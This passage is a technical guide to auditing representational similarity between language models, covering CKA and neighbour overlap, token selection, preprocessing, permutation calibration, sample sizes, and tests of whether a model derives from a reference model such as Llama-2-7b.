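The auditor should rank prompts by these shares, not by how much dropping them raises the score, since someone who searches for prompts that lower a score will always find some. The auditor should also report the dropped prompts, because an update that changes a model's behaviour on only 1% of prompts may show up in exactly those.

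### Which tokens to read

Fine-tuning can change a model's activity on one part of a text and leave the rest almost intact. In *One Model to Translate Them All?*, Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026) fine-tuned eight copies of Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, to translate between English and Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu. Each copy learned one language pair in one direction from roughly 5–10 million sentence pairs. For the analysis, the researchers joined an instruction, a source sentence and its reference translation into one text, then measured the source and target tokens separately and ignored the instruction.

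At the last layer, similarity between checkpoints often stayed above 0.95 on the source tokens but fell below 0.20 in some cases on the target tokens. An auditor who measured only the source tokens would have concluded that fine-tuning had changed very little. Adding more sentences would have made the similarity estimate more precise but would not have corrected that conclusion. The model processes text from left to right, so activity on the source tokens can't depend on the translation that follows.

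The difference on the target side seems to have made the models harder to combine. Gain and colleagues merged the weights of their fine-tuned models into one model and measured translation quality by BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. For translation into English, the best combined model averaged 22, compared with 28–38 for the separate models on their own languages. For translation out of English, where the target languages differ, the best combined model averaged under 4, compared with 13–29. Restoring the upper layers for the target language improved translation, which supports the researchers' view that incompatible target-side activity caused the failure.

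The tokens whose activity changes most can differ between models. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied two models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They computed CKA between training stages separately for activity averaged over the image tokens, the text tokens, and both. In π0.5, activity on the text tokens changed most. In OpenVLA, activity on the text tokens changed little, and the change was mainly in the image-token and joint averages. An audit of OpenVLA's text tokens alone would have missed most of the change.

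The amount of change also poorly predicted how much the robots relied on the text. Blocking π0.5's access to the text while it generated movements barely changed its success rate on three of four task sets, but reduced it from 93.5% to 39% on the fourth. The same intervention reduced OpenVLA's success rate to zero on all four.

An auditor of a language model usually chooses between the last token, an average over tokens, and every token separately. In a model that reads from left to right, only the last token's activity can reflect the whole prompt, and the model's first output token depends directly on that activity, so the last token is a good choice for studying how the model is about to respond. All the prompts should end with the same token, such as the marker that opens the model's turn, because different endings add variation unrelated to the content.

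The translation study also shows the limit of this choice, since activity at the end of a prompt may stay the same while activity during the response changes. To study the response, the auditor should feed both models the same fixed response and read the activity at tokens within it.

Averaging over tokens, or mean pooling, emphasises what the tokens of a prompt have in common. Suppose a fifth of the variance in token activity is common to all the tokens in a prompt, and the rest is independent from token to token. Averaging 50 tokens shrinks the independent part fiftyfold, so the common part makes up 93% of what remains. The score then mostly reflects features such as topic and style. If these vary along fewer directions than individual tokens do, pooling also lowers the effective dimension. The auditor may then need fewer prompts to reach a low chance level, but the score measures something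 different from one computed on individual tokens.

Pooling can hide local changes. If an update completely changed the activity at one token in 50, the pooled score in this example would stay above 0.99, while the score at that token could fall to 0.

Prompt length also affects pooled activity. An average over 5 tokens keeps ten times as much independent variation as an average over 50, so short prompts tend to have more influence. Massive activations increase the effect of length. A value of 1,000 on the first token adds 50 to the average for a 20-token prompt and 10 for a 100-token prompt. If both models have such a value, their pooled activity may mainly encode prompt length, which pushes the score towards 1. The auditor should leave out the first token and delimiters before averaging, and check whether the score changes among prompts of similar length.

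Keeping every token separate preserves local changes, but it requires token positions to match between the two models. They usually match when two versions of a model share a tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Models with different tokenisers split the same sentence differently, so the auditor has to match tokens by the words they cover or average within each word.

| Activity read | Best suited to | Main risk |
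|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | How the model is about to respond | Misses changes later in the response |
| Average over a defined span | Topic, style and other broad features | Dilutes local changes and can encode length |
| Each token separately | Changes at particular positions | Tokens from one prompt are not independent |

### Centring and rescaling

Skipping the centring step in CKA can make unrelated models look almost identical, because the average pattern in each model adds a large constant to every entry of its Gram matrix. For example, if the average pattern in each model is as strong as a typical prompt's deviation from it, then with 200 prompts and an effective dimension of 50, the cosine between the uncentred Gram matrices of two unrelated models would be about 0.98.

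In RSA, the effect of centring depends on the distance measure. Centring doesn't change Euclidean distances between patterns, but it changes the angles between them. Dujmović and colleagues cite work by Ramírez, who found that subtracting the mean could reorder the similarities between stimuli and make clearly different distance tables highly correlated. An auditor who uses cosine or correlation distances therefore has to report whether they centred the patterns first. The mimic effect occurs with or without centring.

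Scaling each centred pattern to the same length limits the influence of very strong responses. In the earlier example with two outlying prompts, it would raise debiased CKA from 0.20 to about 0.99. Both scores are valid, but the first reflects the strength of the responses as well as their direction, while the second reflects only direction. Scaling would therefore hide an update that made some responses ten times stronger without changing their direction.

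The auditor can also divide each unit's activity by its standard deviation, which stops a few large units from dominating. In the earlier example with one huge unit, this raises the effective dimension from about 2 to about 300. The score then depends on the choice of units, so rotating a network's activity before this step could change the score. For two versions of one model, the auditor should divide both by the old version's standard deviations, because using separate ones would erase any change in the strength of individual units.

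Preprocessing changes the effective dimension, as clipping did for OpenLLaMA, so it also changes the required sample size. The auditor should choose the preprocessing before the pilot and use it in both the pilot and the main run. Trying several methods and reporting the highest score would make the models look more similar than they are.

### Setting the number of prompts for each behaviour

A random sample of traffic contains few examples of rare behaviours. If 1% of prompts are requests that a model should refuse, a sample of 10,000 contains about 100 of them. These prompts may barely affect the overall score, even if an update completely changed how the model processes them.

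The auditor should therefore divide the prompts into strata, or groups, according to the behaviours the audit is about, and set a sample size for each:

1. Name the behaviour, the population of prompts that should produce it, and the tokens that should reflect it.
2. Draw a pilot of about 200 independent prompts from each stratum. Include prompts that break obvious shortcuts, such as harmless requests with alarming vocabulary.
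3. Compute debiased CKA within each stratum, check for influential inputs, and estimate the standard error.
4. Calculate n for the stratum from its pilot standard error, using the same formula as for a single sample.
5. Report a separate score for each stratum, alongside a score for a random sample of ordinary traffic.

The following table uses invented pilot results and a target standard error of 0.005.

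| Stratum | Share of traffic | Pilot standard error | Prompts needed in the stratum | Random traffic needed to find them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 30% | 0.010 | 800 | 2,700 |
| Languages other than English | 10% | 0.008 | 510 | 5,100 |
| Requests to refuse | 1% | 0.015 | 1,800 | 180,000 |

The stratum with the least traffic needs the most prompts here, so dividing a fixed budget in proportion to traffic would give that stratum too few. The target can also differ between strata, since a small change in refusals may matter more than the same change in casual conversation.

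The scores within strata don't average to the overall score, because the overall score also compares prompts from different strata. As in the example with five topics, two models can represent the differences between strata similarly but the differences within each stratum differently. If a stratum mixes topics, the auditor needs to run the same check on it, subtracting each topic's average pattern and recomputing the score.

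Testing many strata increases the risk of a false alarm. With ten independent strata and a 5% significance level in each, an auditor has a 40% chance of flagging at least one when nothing has changed. Using a 0.5% level in each stratum lowers that chance to about 5%. Each stratum then needs about 1.7 times as many prompts to keep an 80% chance of detecting the same difference.

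## Comparing scores across layers and models of different sizes

Suppose a small language model has a plain CKA score of 0.34 with a reference model, and a larger one scores 0.38. The larger model may be no more similar to the reference, because the plain CKA score expected by chance rises with effective dimension, which is often higher in larger models. If the auditor reports the score of the best-matching layers, a deeper model is also more likely to get a high score by chance, because it has more layers to choose from. Shuffling the inputs can correct for both effects, but researchers disagree about whether the correction also removes real differences.

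### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues compare each score with the scores that the same activations produce when the inputs no longer match:

1. Compute the score s for the correctly paired activation matrices.
2. Shuffle the rows of one matrix at random and recompute the score. Repeat this K times.
3. Sort the observed score and the K shuffled scores into one list. The threshold τ is the score 95% of the way up the list, rounding up. With 200 shuffles, it is the 191st of 201 scores.
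4. Rescale the observed score, setting any negative result to 0:

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

A perfect score stays at 1, and anything at or below the threshold becomes 0. If the thresholds for the two models above were 0.14 and 0.18, their calibrated scores would be 0.23 and 0.24, so most of the gap would disappear.

For plain CKA, this rescaling nearly reverses the inflation from self-similarities, and Gröger and colleagues found that their calibrated scores closely matched debiased CKA. An auditor who already uses debiased CKA on one pair of layers therefore gains little from the rescaling. But permutation calibration works for any score with a known maximum, including scores that have no debiasing formula. It also takes little compute, because shuffling only reorders the rows and columns of a Gram matrix. On one consumer graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair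 of layers.

Another option is to divide the excess over the shuffled average by the standard deviation of the shuffled scores. Gröger and colleagues found that this gave misleading results when the shuffled scores were skewed. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes audits of different sizes impossible to compare. The same debiased CKA of 0.6 is about 21 standard deviations above chance with 50 inputs and about 420 with 1,000.

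### Searching for the best layers

An auditor often doesn't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 such pairs. If 100 of these pairs each had an independent 5% chance of exceeding their threshold by luck, at least one would do so 99% of the time. Neighbouring layers have similar activity, so the pairs are not independent and the real chance is lower.

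Gröger and colleagues prove that the highest score among M pairs of unrelated layers exceeds the chance level, on average, by at most a constant times σ√(ln M), where σ measures the spread of the pairs' chance scores. In a simulation with random activations, the highest plain CKA score rose as they increased the number of layers per model from 2 to 128. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the highest result didn't prevent the rise.

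Their solution is to set the threshold from the highest scores that shuffled data produce. For each repetition, the auditor draws one shuffle, applies it to every layer of the second model, rescores all the layer pairs and keeps only the highest score. Using the same shuffle for all layers preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers. If the auditor shuffled each layer separately, the 1,024 pairs would behave more like 1,024 separate attempts, and the threshold would usually be too high. Brain-imaging researchers face the same problem when they test thousands of points in a scan, and *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes the same remedy of recording the highest statistic in the whole image for each shuffle.

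With enough inputs, comparing more layers hardly raises the highest score expected by chance. The highest of 1,000 independent scores from a bell curve is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. For debiased CKA, that gap is about 0.09 with 50 inputs but only 0.0045 with 1,024. The inflation was even smaller in the real models Shi and colleagues examined. Across 136 pairs of a vision model and a language model, the highest score after shuffling was on average only 0.00006 above the average shuffled score for the layer pair with the highest chance level.

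The proof by Gröger and colleagues assumes that all layer pairs have the same chance level. With plain CKA, the chance level differs between pairs because effective dimension varies from layer to layer. The threshold for the maximum score therefore depends mainly on the layer pair with the highest chance level.

### A trend that weakened after calibration

Gröger and colleagues used their method to test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if one network learned from images and another from text.

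The test used 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia. Vision models from five families processed the images and language models from three families processed the captions, giving 204 pairs of models. Each pair's score was the highest over all layers. The researchers then calculated how strongly the scores correlated with the language model's capability, before and after calibration.

| Score | Correlation with capability, before | After |
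|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Neighbour overlap is the share of each input's k nearest inputs that two models have in common. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on how the inputs are arranged overall.

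They also argue that models don't converge on how close the neighbours are. Their evidence comes from a version of CKA that replaces dot products with a measure of closeness that falls off quickly with distance. At the narrowest setting, raw scores were near 1 and calibrated scores near 0. This is weak evidence, because at that setting each input may be close only to itself, leaving almost no information about distances to compare.

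### When calibration reverses a trend

Shi and colleagues argue that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself remove or reverse a trend. If the highest chance level grows faster with model size than the highest score, the calibrated score falls even though the raw score rises.

Language models from four families were each compared with the same 17 vision models. The trend for each family is the rank correlation between score and model size, averaged over the vision models. A trend of 1 means that the score rose at every step in size for every vision model, and −1 means that it always fell.

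| Language models | Plain CKA, best layers | Calibrated, best layers | Debiased, best layers | Calibrated, middle layers | Calibrated, last layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 | −0.38 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

On LLaMA-1, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. From the 7-billion to the 30-billion-parameter model, the threshold rose by 0.033 and the highest score by only 0.014. Before comparing any of the new models, Shi and colleagues had used the individual models' effective dimensions to predict a drop. Their similar prediction for Pythia failed because the raw score rose almost four times as fast as the threshold. At middle or last layers chosen in advance, the calibrated trend stayed positive in all four model families.

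Debiased CKA helps show when the calibration went wrong, because its chance level is zero at every layer. In BLOOMZ, the debiased trend is 0.83, so calibration seems to have removed a real increase. The highest chance level was usually in the first two layers of the language model, while most of the best matches were near the end. The calibration therefore subtracted the chance level of layers that did not produce the reported score. When Shi and colleagues instead subtracted the threshold of the best-matching layers, the trend was 0.76.

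In LLaMA-1, the best matches and the highest chance level were both in late layers, and the trend with model size was still −0.91 after subtracting the threshold of the best-matching layers. Debiased CKA also fell with size. The increase in plain CKA at the best layers was therefore probably chance similarity, as Gröger and colleagues would expect. Similarity at the middle and last layers still increased, so whether similarity increases with model size depends on which layers the comparison uses.

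These trends are also less certain than they appear from the correlations. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three model sizes each in this test, so even a perfect trend has a p-value of at least 1/6. Preprocessing can also reverse a trend. For the middle layers of BLOOMZ, after subtracting the shuffled average, the CKA trend was 0.70 when extreme activations were clipped and −1.00 when they were not. The trend for neighbour overlap changed from 0.84 with clipping to −0.92 without it.

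The two groups' overall results also differ. Across 187 pairs of models, Shi and colleagues found that calibration lowered the correlation between plain CKA and capability from 0.50 to 0.40, while Gröger and colleagues reported a much larger drop, from 0.86 to 0.45. For debiased CKA, the correlation hardly changed in Shi and colleagues' results, from 0.37 to 0.36, but fell from 0.65 to −0.01 in Gröger and colleagues'. That fall is hard to explain because, with 1,024 inputs, the threshold for debiased CKA should be around 0.01 or less, so calibration should barely alter the scores. Shi and colleagues do not resolve the discrepancy. Their set of models lacked the largest LLaMA-1, but this wouldn't explain why calibration changed Gröger and colleagues' debiased scores so much.

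A third paper, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), disputes the conclusion that only local structure converges. It compared minimum spanning trees, which connect all n inputs through n − 1 links with the smallest possible total distance. After the same calibration, the share of links common to both models still rose with capability, but the rise weakened when the lengths of the links also had to match. The paper concludes that models converge more on which inputs are connected, both locally and globally, than on distances.

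However, spanning trees may not be a good test of global structure, because a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that two models shared. The other shared links were more common than expected by chance in nearly all pairs of models, but they showed no established trend with model size.

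### Neighbour overlap depends on sample size

The chance level of neighbour overlap is simple to derive. After shuffling, each of the other n − 1 inputs is equally likely to be among an input's k nearest in the second model. Each of the k neighbours from the first model therefore has a k/(n − 1) chance of being a neighbour in the second, so

chance level = k / (n − 1)

With k = 10 and n = 1,024, the neighbour overlap expected by chance is about 0.0098. It doesn't depend on width or effective dimension, so calibration subtracts almost the same amount from every pair of models and rarely changes their order. This explains why the trend in neighbour overlap remained after calibration.

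But the number of inputs also determines what neighbour overlap measures. The ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 prompts, but the closest 0.001% of a million. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a car. In a large collection, the nearest neighbour may be another car in the same pose for a vision model, and a caption about the same make of car for a language model. In a small collection, the same picture may be nearest for both models because there is no closer alternative.

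Koepke and colleagues kept the same 1,024 images and captions as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. For one vision model and one language model, overlap at k = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. Chance overlap was already below 0.01 with 1,024 pairs, so it can't explain the fall. When k was set to 1% of the collection (k = n/100), overlap remained stable. Pairs of image models and pairs of text models still had overlaps of 0.35–0.62 in the larger collections.

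The trend with capability also depended on how much of the collection the neighbours covered. Stronger language models agreed more with the vision model at k = 10 among 1,024 pairs, but not at k = 10 among a million. The trend returned when k was raised to n/100. Koepke and colleagues therefore object to calling the surviving similarity local, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the collection. In their view, vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details within them differently.

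Shi and colleagues interpret the fall as at least partly a change of scale. Neighbour overlap drops when the second model moves inputs across the boundary between the k nearest and the rest. Adding inputs at a fixed k brings this boundary closer, so smaller disagreements about distance are enough to replace a neighbour. They tested this on nested sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned images, always with k = 10:

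| Models compared | How overlap changes when n quadruples |
|---|---|
| Same language model, different training seeds | Falls by about 1% |
| Two vision models | Falls by about 25% |
| Vision model and language model | Falls by about 55% |
| Chance level | Falls by about 75% |

At the same k/n, median overlaps differed from those for k = 10 by at most 4% for k = 100 and by up to 19% for k = 1. These percentages follow from the median slopes that Shi and colleagues report.

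The two accounts are largely compatible. Overlap doesn't have to fall as inputs are added, as the training seeds show, so the fall does reflect detailed differences between vision and language models. But it doesn't contradict the higher overlap among 1,024 pairs, which measures agreement at a coarser scale.

An auditor who increases the sample from 1,000 to 10,000 prompts should therefore raise k from 10 to 100. Leaving k at 10 would measure finer structure instead of estimating the original score more precisely. The auditor should also scale k with subset size when using subsets of a pilot to check whether a score has settled. Near-duplicate prompts should be removed because both models match them easily. Koepke and colleagues found that most of the remaining matches in their largest collections were near-duplicates that their filter had missed.

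CKA doesn't change scale in this way, but it gives most weight to broad structure. In a separate test with detailed image captions, Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of vision and language models scored 83–92% as high as pairs of vision models on CKA, but only 51–58% as high on rank-based RSA. Three directions accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA. Two models can therefore have a high CKA score and still differ substantially in finer distinctions.

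### How many shuffles a p-value needs

The same shuffles give a p-value, which is the probability of a score at least as high as the observed one if the pairing of inputs made no difference. If b of the K shuffled scores are at least as high as the observed score, then

p = (b + 1) / (K + 1)

The added 1 counts the original pairing as one of the possible arrangements. Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that the simpler b/K can give a p-value of zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify. The error is small in a single test but serious in a large search. If an auditor tested 1,024 unrelated layer pairs with 200 shuffles each, b/K would give about five p-values of exactly zero, which would remain significant after any correction for multiple tests.

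*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows that the formula is exact when the shuffles give distinct scores and exclude the original pairing. Drawing shuffles independently makes it slightly conservative, but this hardly matters with dozens of prompts because there are so many possible orders. It does matter with very few inputs, as in the four-input example, where even the perfect debiased score has a p-value of 1/3 because a third of the shuffles match it.

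The smallest possible p-value is 1/(K + 1), which sets a minimum number of shuffles for any claim. A p-value close to the significance level needs many more, since a second set of shuffles could otherwise reverse the decision. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2016), in *Faster permutation inference in brain imaging*, call the probability of such a reversal the resampling risk. *An adaptive permutation approach for genome-wide association study* gives a formula for the number of shuffles that keeps the standard error of the p-value to a fraction c of the significance level α:

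K = (1 − α) / (c²α)

| Significance level α | Minimum shuffles | Shuffles for a standard error of one tenth of α |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 1,900 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 9,900 |
| 0.005 | 199 | 19,900 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 99,900 |

The last column matters only for borderline results. If the observed score is far above every shuffled score, the minimum number of shuffles is enough. If it isn't, the auditor can save time by stopping once a fixed number of shuffled scores have matched or exceeded it, a method that Winkler and colleagues also describe. For the calibrated score itself, Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles.

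Testing more pairs of models raises the minimum number of shuffles needed per pair. To keep the chance of any false positive below 5% across 204 pairs, the simplest correction divides 0.05 by 204, which requires at least 4,079 shuffles per pair. Gröger and colleagues used up to 500 shuffles with a more lenient correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

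### What a small p-value leaves open

A shuffle test can only reject the hypothesis that two models' responses to the same inputs are unrelated. In the test by Gröger and colleagues, all 204 pairs of vision and language models had p-values below 0.05, and most reached about 0.002, the lowest value possible with 500 shuffles, although the models had different training data and different kinds of input. A p-value of 0.002 between two language models is therefore no evidence that one derives from the other, especially since independently trained language models are quite similar.

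More shuffles make the threshold and p-value more precise, but they don't narrow the error bar around the observed score or provide a comparison with unrelated language models or harmless updates. Related prompts, such as paraphrases, still have to stay together in every shuffle.

### What to fix before the audit

An auditor who tries several layers, values of k and preprocessing methods can find a trend in either direction, as BLOOMZ and LLaMA-1 show. They should choose the following settings before computing any scores between models:

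- **Probe inputs:** Use the same prompts and the same n for every comparison.
- **Layers:** For two versions of one model, compare each layer with its counterpart. For models of different depths, use fixed relative positions, such as the middle and last layers.
- **Estimator:** Use debiased CKA when reading whole layers, with the same preprocessing for every model.
- **Neighbours:** Set k as a share of n. Since results for k = 1 were less stable, k should be at least 10, so measuring the closest 1% takes at least 1,000 prompts and the closest 0.1% takes 10,000.
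- **Shuffles:** Choose the significance level and the number of shuffles together, allowing for the number of tests.

If the auditor has to search for the best layers, they should use debiased CKA, apply the same shuffle to every layer, and report which layers gave the highest score. With plain CKA, they would also need to report which layers set the threshold, because a difference between two models could come entirely from those layers.

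## Testing whether a model derives from a reference model

A model owner who suspects copying needs to know how high an unrelated model can score on similarity. REEF, the method Zhang and colleagues proposed for tracing copies, seemed to separate copies from unrelated models with only 200 prompts. When other researchers tried it on newer models, the two groups' scores overlapped.

### How REEF separated Llama 2 from other models

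Zhang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7b, their reference model, with suspect models that included fine-tuned versions of it, a version stored at lower numerical precision, and unrelated models such as Qwen-1.5-7b, Baichuan-2-7b and Mistral-7b. They ran 200 prompts from TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions, through each model and computed plain CKA between the layers of each suspect and those of Llama-2-7b. Average CKA was 0.96 for derived models and 0.24 for unrelated ones. At layer 18 alone, the averages were 0.997 and 0.222, so they used only that layer in most later tests.

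They also varied the number of prompts from 10 to 1,000 in steps of 10, using five derived and five unrelated models. Most scores settled after 200–300 prompts. Scores for derived models stayed close to 1 throughout, while those for unrelated models fell gradually to below 0.2 as the number of prompts increased.

The chance-level formula predicts both patterns. With an effective dimension of 50, unrelated activity would score about 0.85 on 10 prompts, 0.20 on 200 and 0.05 on 1,000. A derived model with a true score near 1 would stay near 1 at every sample size, because chance similarity can barely raise a score that is already so high. The test therefore shows how many prompts are needed to lower the scores of unrelated models, but it provides little evidence of how precisely 200 prompts measure a derived model whose true score is, say, 0.8.

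The gap between the groups also depended on the prompts. It was about 0.8 on TruthfulQA but only 0.5 on ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about minority groups, many of them hateful. If derived models again scored close to 1, the unrelated models must have averaged around 0.5 on ToxiGen, regardless of how many prompts the researchers ran. Zhang and colleagues recommend TruthfulQA because it gave the widest gap of the five datasets they tried. But they chose it using the same ten models, so the gap may be narrower for other models.

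### Newer models overlap

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues repeated the test on the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven newer models, including Llama-3.1-8b, Qwen2.5-7b and OLMo-2-7b. They again used layer 18 and 200 TruthfulQA prompts. The 14 models form seven related pairs, each made up of a base model and its own instruction-tuned version. The other 84 pairs are unrelated.

With plain CKA, related pairs averaged 0.843 and unrelated pairs 0.718. Every unrelated pair scored above 0.5, which Tang and colleagues take as REEF's threshold. Debiasing lowered the averages to 0.801 and 0.646, which widened the gap slightly, but the groups still overlapped. The base version of Qwen3-1.7b scored higher with the base version of Qwen2.5-7b (0.685) than with its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

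That example is weaker evidence than it looks, because both Qwen models come from the same developer, which may have reused training data, and another 200 prompts might reverse a difference of 0.011. A larger test by Tang and colleagues gives firmer evidence against the threshold. They compared 14 reference models with 56 candidates, including merged, compressed and distilled models. REEF scored all 98 related pairs and all 672 unrelated pairs above 0.5.

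REEF does better when the auditor only has to rank candidates. *Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026) tested it on 34 models, 22 of which had a documented parent. A derived pair outscored a pair from different model families about 97% of the time. REEF ranked the right parent first in 15 of the 22 cases and among the top three in 21. Six of the 22 models were compressed copies of their parents, and such copies are probably easier to recognise than heavily retrained models.

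Ranking candidate parents can't establish that a model derives from the top one, because some candidate always comes first, even if the true parent isn't on the list. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, recommend reporting the share of true relationships a method detects at a fixed maximum false-positive rate. *SELF* (2025) reports that REEF detected 63% of related models at a 1% false-positive rate on LeafBench, a benchmark of models built from known base models.

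### Why a stable score can fail to separate the groups

Adding prompts brings a score closer to its true value, but the true score between two unrelated models may be high. In Tang and colleagues' test of seven unrelated pretrained models, debiased scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.80. Llama-3.1-8b and Mistral-7b, which come from different developers, scored 0.774. With random weights, the average score was 0.46 and most pairs fell between 0.31 and 0.54, so training accounted for much of the similarity.

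More prompts can reduce only the part of the spread in scores that comes from sampling prompts. As a hypothetical example, suppose the true scores of unrelated pairs have a standard deviation of 0.05, and that using 200 prompts adds a standard error of 0.03. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of about 0.058. Using 2,000 prompts would reduce it to about 0.051, and no number of prompts would take it below 0.05. In any audit that compares models this way, the spread of the true scores sets the same kind of limit.

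Shared training data is one likely reason unrelated models become alike. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) studied this with a different score. They gave 32 models 250 short prompts, read the 20 most likely next words or word pieces from a late layer, and measured how much the lists overlapped.

| Relationship | Pairs | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Trained separately on identical data | 3 | 0.48 |
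| Fine-tuned model and its documented base | 3 | 0.39 |
| Same developer, next generation | 30 | 0.37 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.22 |

Models that shared data but no weights were more alike than models that shared weights. The top two averages each come from only three pairs, but models from other organisations trained on the same collection of text were also unusually similar, including one with a different type of architecture.

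Two models trained on the same data were already noticeably similar after 0.7% of training, when they ranked the correct answer in their top 20 predictions for only 2% of factual prompts. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that shared data contributes to the similarity and that growing competence can't fully explain it. CKA may respond to shared data differently, but an auditor should expect the unrelated models most easily mistaken for derivatives to be those with similar training data.

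### Why the two papers disagree about unrelated models

At layer 18, the average similarity between unrelated models was 0.222 in Zhang and colleagues' test and 0.718 in Tang and colleagues'. Chance similarity can't explain the difference, because Tang and colleagues' average is still 0.646 after debiasing. Neither paper tests the other possible causes against each other, so what follows is inference.

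The choice of pairs is probably part of the answer, as Zhang and colleagues' own results suggest. They also tested FuseLLM-7b, which combines knowledge from Llama-2-7b, OpenLLaMA-2-7b and MPT-7b but has almost the same weights as Llama-2-7b. Its CKA score was 0.9996 with Llama-2-7b, 0.67 with OpenLLaMA and 0.62 with MPT. CKA is the cosine of an angle, and the angle between two models can't exceed the sum of their angles to a third. FuseLLM is 1.6 degrees from Llama-2-7b and 47.8 degrees from OpenLLaMA. If all the comparisons used the same prompts and layers, Llama-2-7b and OpenLLaMA are therefore at most 49.4 degrees apart, and their score must be at least 0.65. The same calculation gives at least 0.60 for Llama-2-7b and MPT.

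Llama-2-7b, OpenLLaMA and MPT all started from separate random weights, so some unrelated pairs of that generation scored far above 0.24. These high scores also undermine the claim that REEF identified OpenLLaMA and MPT as sources of FuseLLM, since Llama-2-7b would score about as high with both. They are hard to reconcile with another part of the paper, which describes the similarity between Llama-2-7b and an OpenLLaMA model as low.

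The age of the models may also matter, because newer models train on more text and their developers may draw on more of the same sources. *AttnDiff* (2026), which applies CKA to features of a model's attention patterns, shows a similar jump. Eight unrelated models averaged 0.165 in the original paper, but Tang and colleagues measured an average of 0.751 with the same method on their newer models.

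A mismatch in effective dimension could also lower a score, even if the models represent the same things. If one model's activity varies almost entirely along a single direction and another's is spread evenly over 50, their CKA can't exceed 1/√50, or about 0.14. A few very large activations in Llama-2-7b could have caused such a mismatch with some of the unrelated models.

The two teams also seem to have run REEF differently. Both applied it to the same six pruned versions of Llama-2-7b, which are smaller models made by removing parts of the original. For five of them, Zhang and colleagues report scores of 0.93–0.97, while Tang and colleagues report 0.42–0.67. The difference may come from preprocessing. Zeng and colleagues divide each unit's activity by its standard deviation and describe this as REEF's convention, whereas the formulas Tang and colleagues give include only centring. Without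 the division, a few units with highly variable activity can dominate the score.

Running Zhang and colleagues' unrelated models through the later procedure would show how much of the gap comes from the models. Until then, an auditor can't safely reuse a threshold from either paper.

### Reference models are a sample too

The auditor has to set the threshold using models whose history is known, measured with the same prompts, layers and preprocessing as the suspect model. Unrelated models show how often the test would wrongly flag a model as a derivative, and known derivatives show how often it would miss one. Both groups are samples, and they are usually much smaller than the sample of prompts.

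Suppose the auditor fixes a threshold and then tests 20 independent unrelated pairs, none of which exceeds it. The observed false-positive rate is zero, but the true rate p could be higher. The probability that all 20 pairs stay below the threshold is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

None of the 20 pairs exceeded the threshold, but the false-positive rate could still be as high as 14%. If one pair had exceeded it, this upper bound would rise to about 22%.

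| Independent unrelated pairs, none above the threshold | Upper bound on the false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The bound is the same if the auditor sets the threshold at the highest of the 20 scores. A new unrelated pair would then exceed it about 1 time in 21 on average, but an unlucky sample could leave the threshold much too low. Changing the prompts or the layer after seeing the scores would invalidate the bound, so the auditor should make those choices using other models.

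Even a low false-positive rate matters in a large search. At a rate of 1%, an auditor who screened 200 unrelated models would wrongly flag about two of them.

By the same calculation, a test that scores seven out of seven known derivatives above the threshold might still miss up to 35% of derivatives. The sample should match the kinds of derivation the auditor suspects, because a compressed copy is much easier to detect than a small model pruned from a larger one.

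### Pairs that share a model

Twenty models form 190 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent observations. If one model has an unusual pattern of activity, all 19 of its scores may be unusually high or low. Scores can also constrain one another directly, as they did for FuseLLM.

If half the variance in the scores comes from differences between individual models and half is specific to each pair, the average of all 91 pairs among 14 models is about as precise as the average of 13 independent pairs. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports averages over 91 pairs, of which at most seven could be chosen so that no two share a model.

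The number of models an auditor needs depends on the claim. For a threshold that applies to any reference model, 20 independent pairs require 40 independently trained models. For a threshold that applies only to Llama-2-7b, the auditor can compare 20 unrelated models with that one reference. Using the same reference for all 20 scores is not a problem, because every future comparison will use it too. The 20 models must still be independent of one another.

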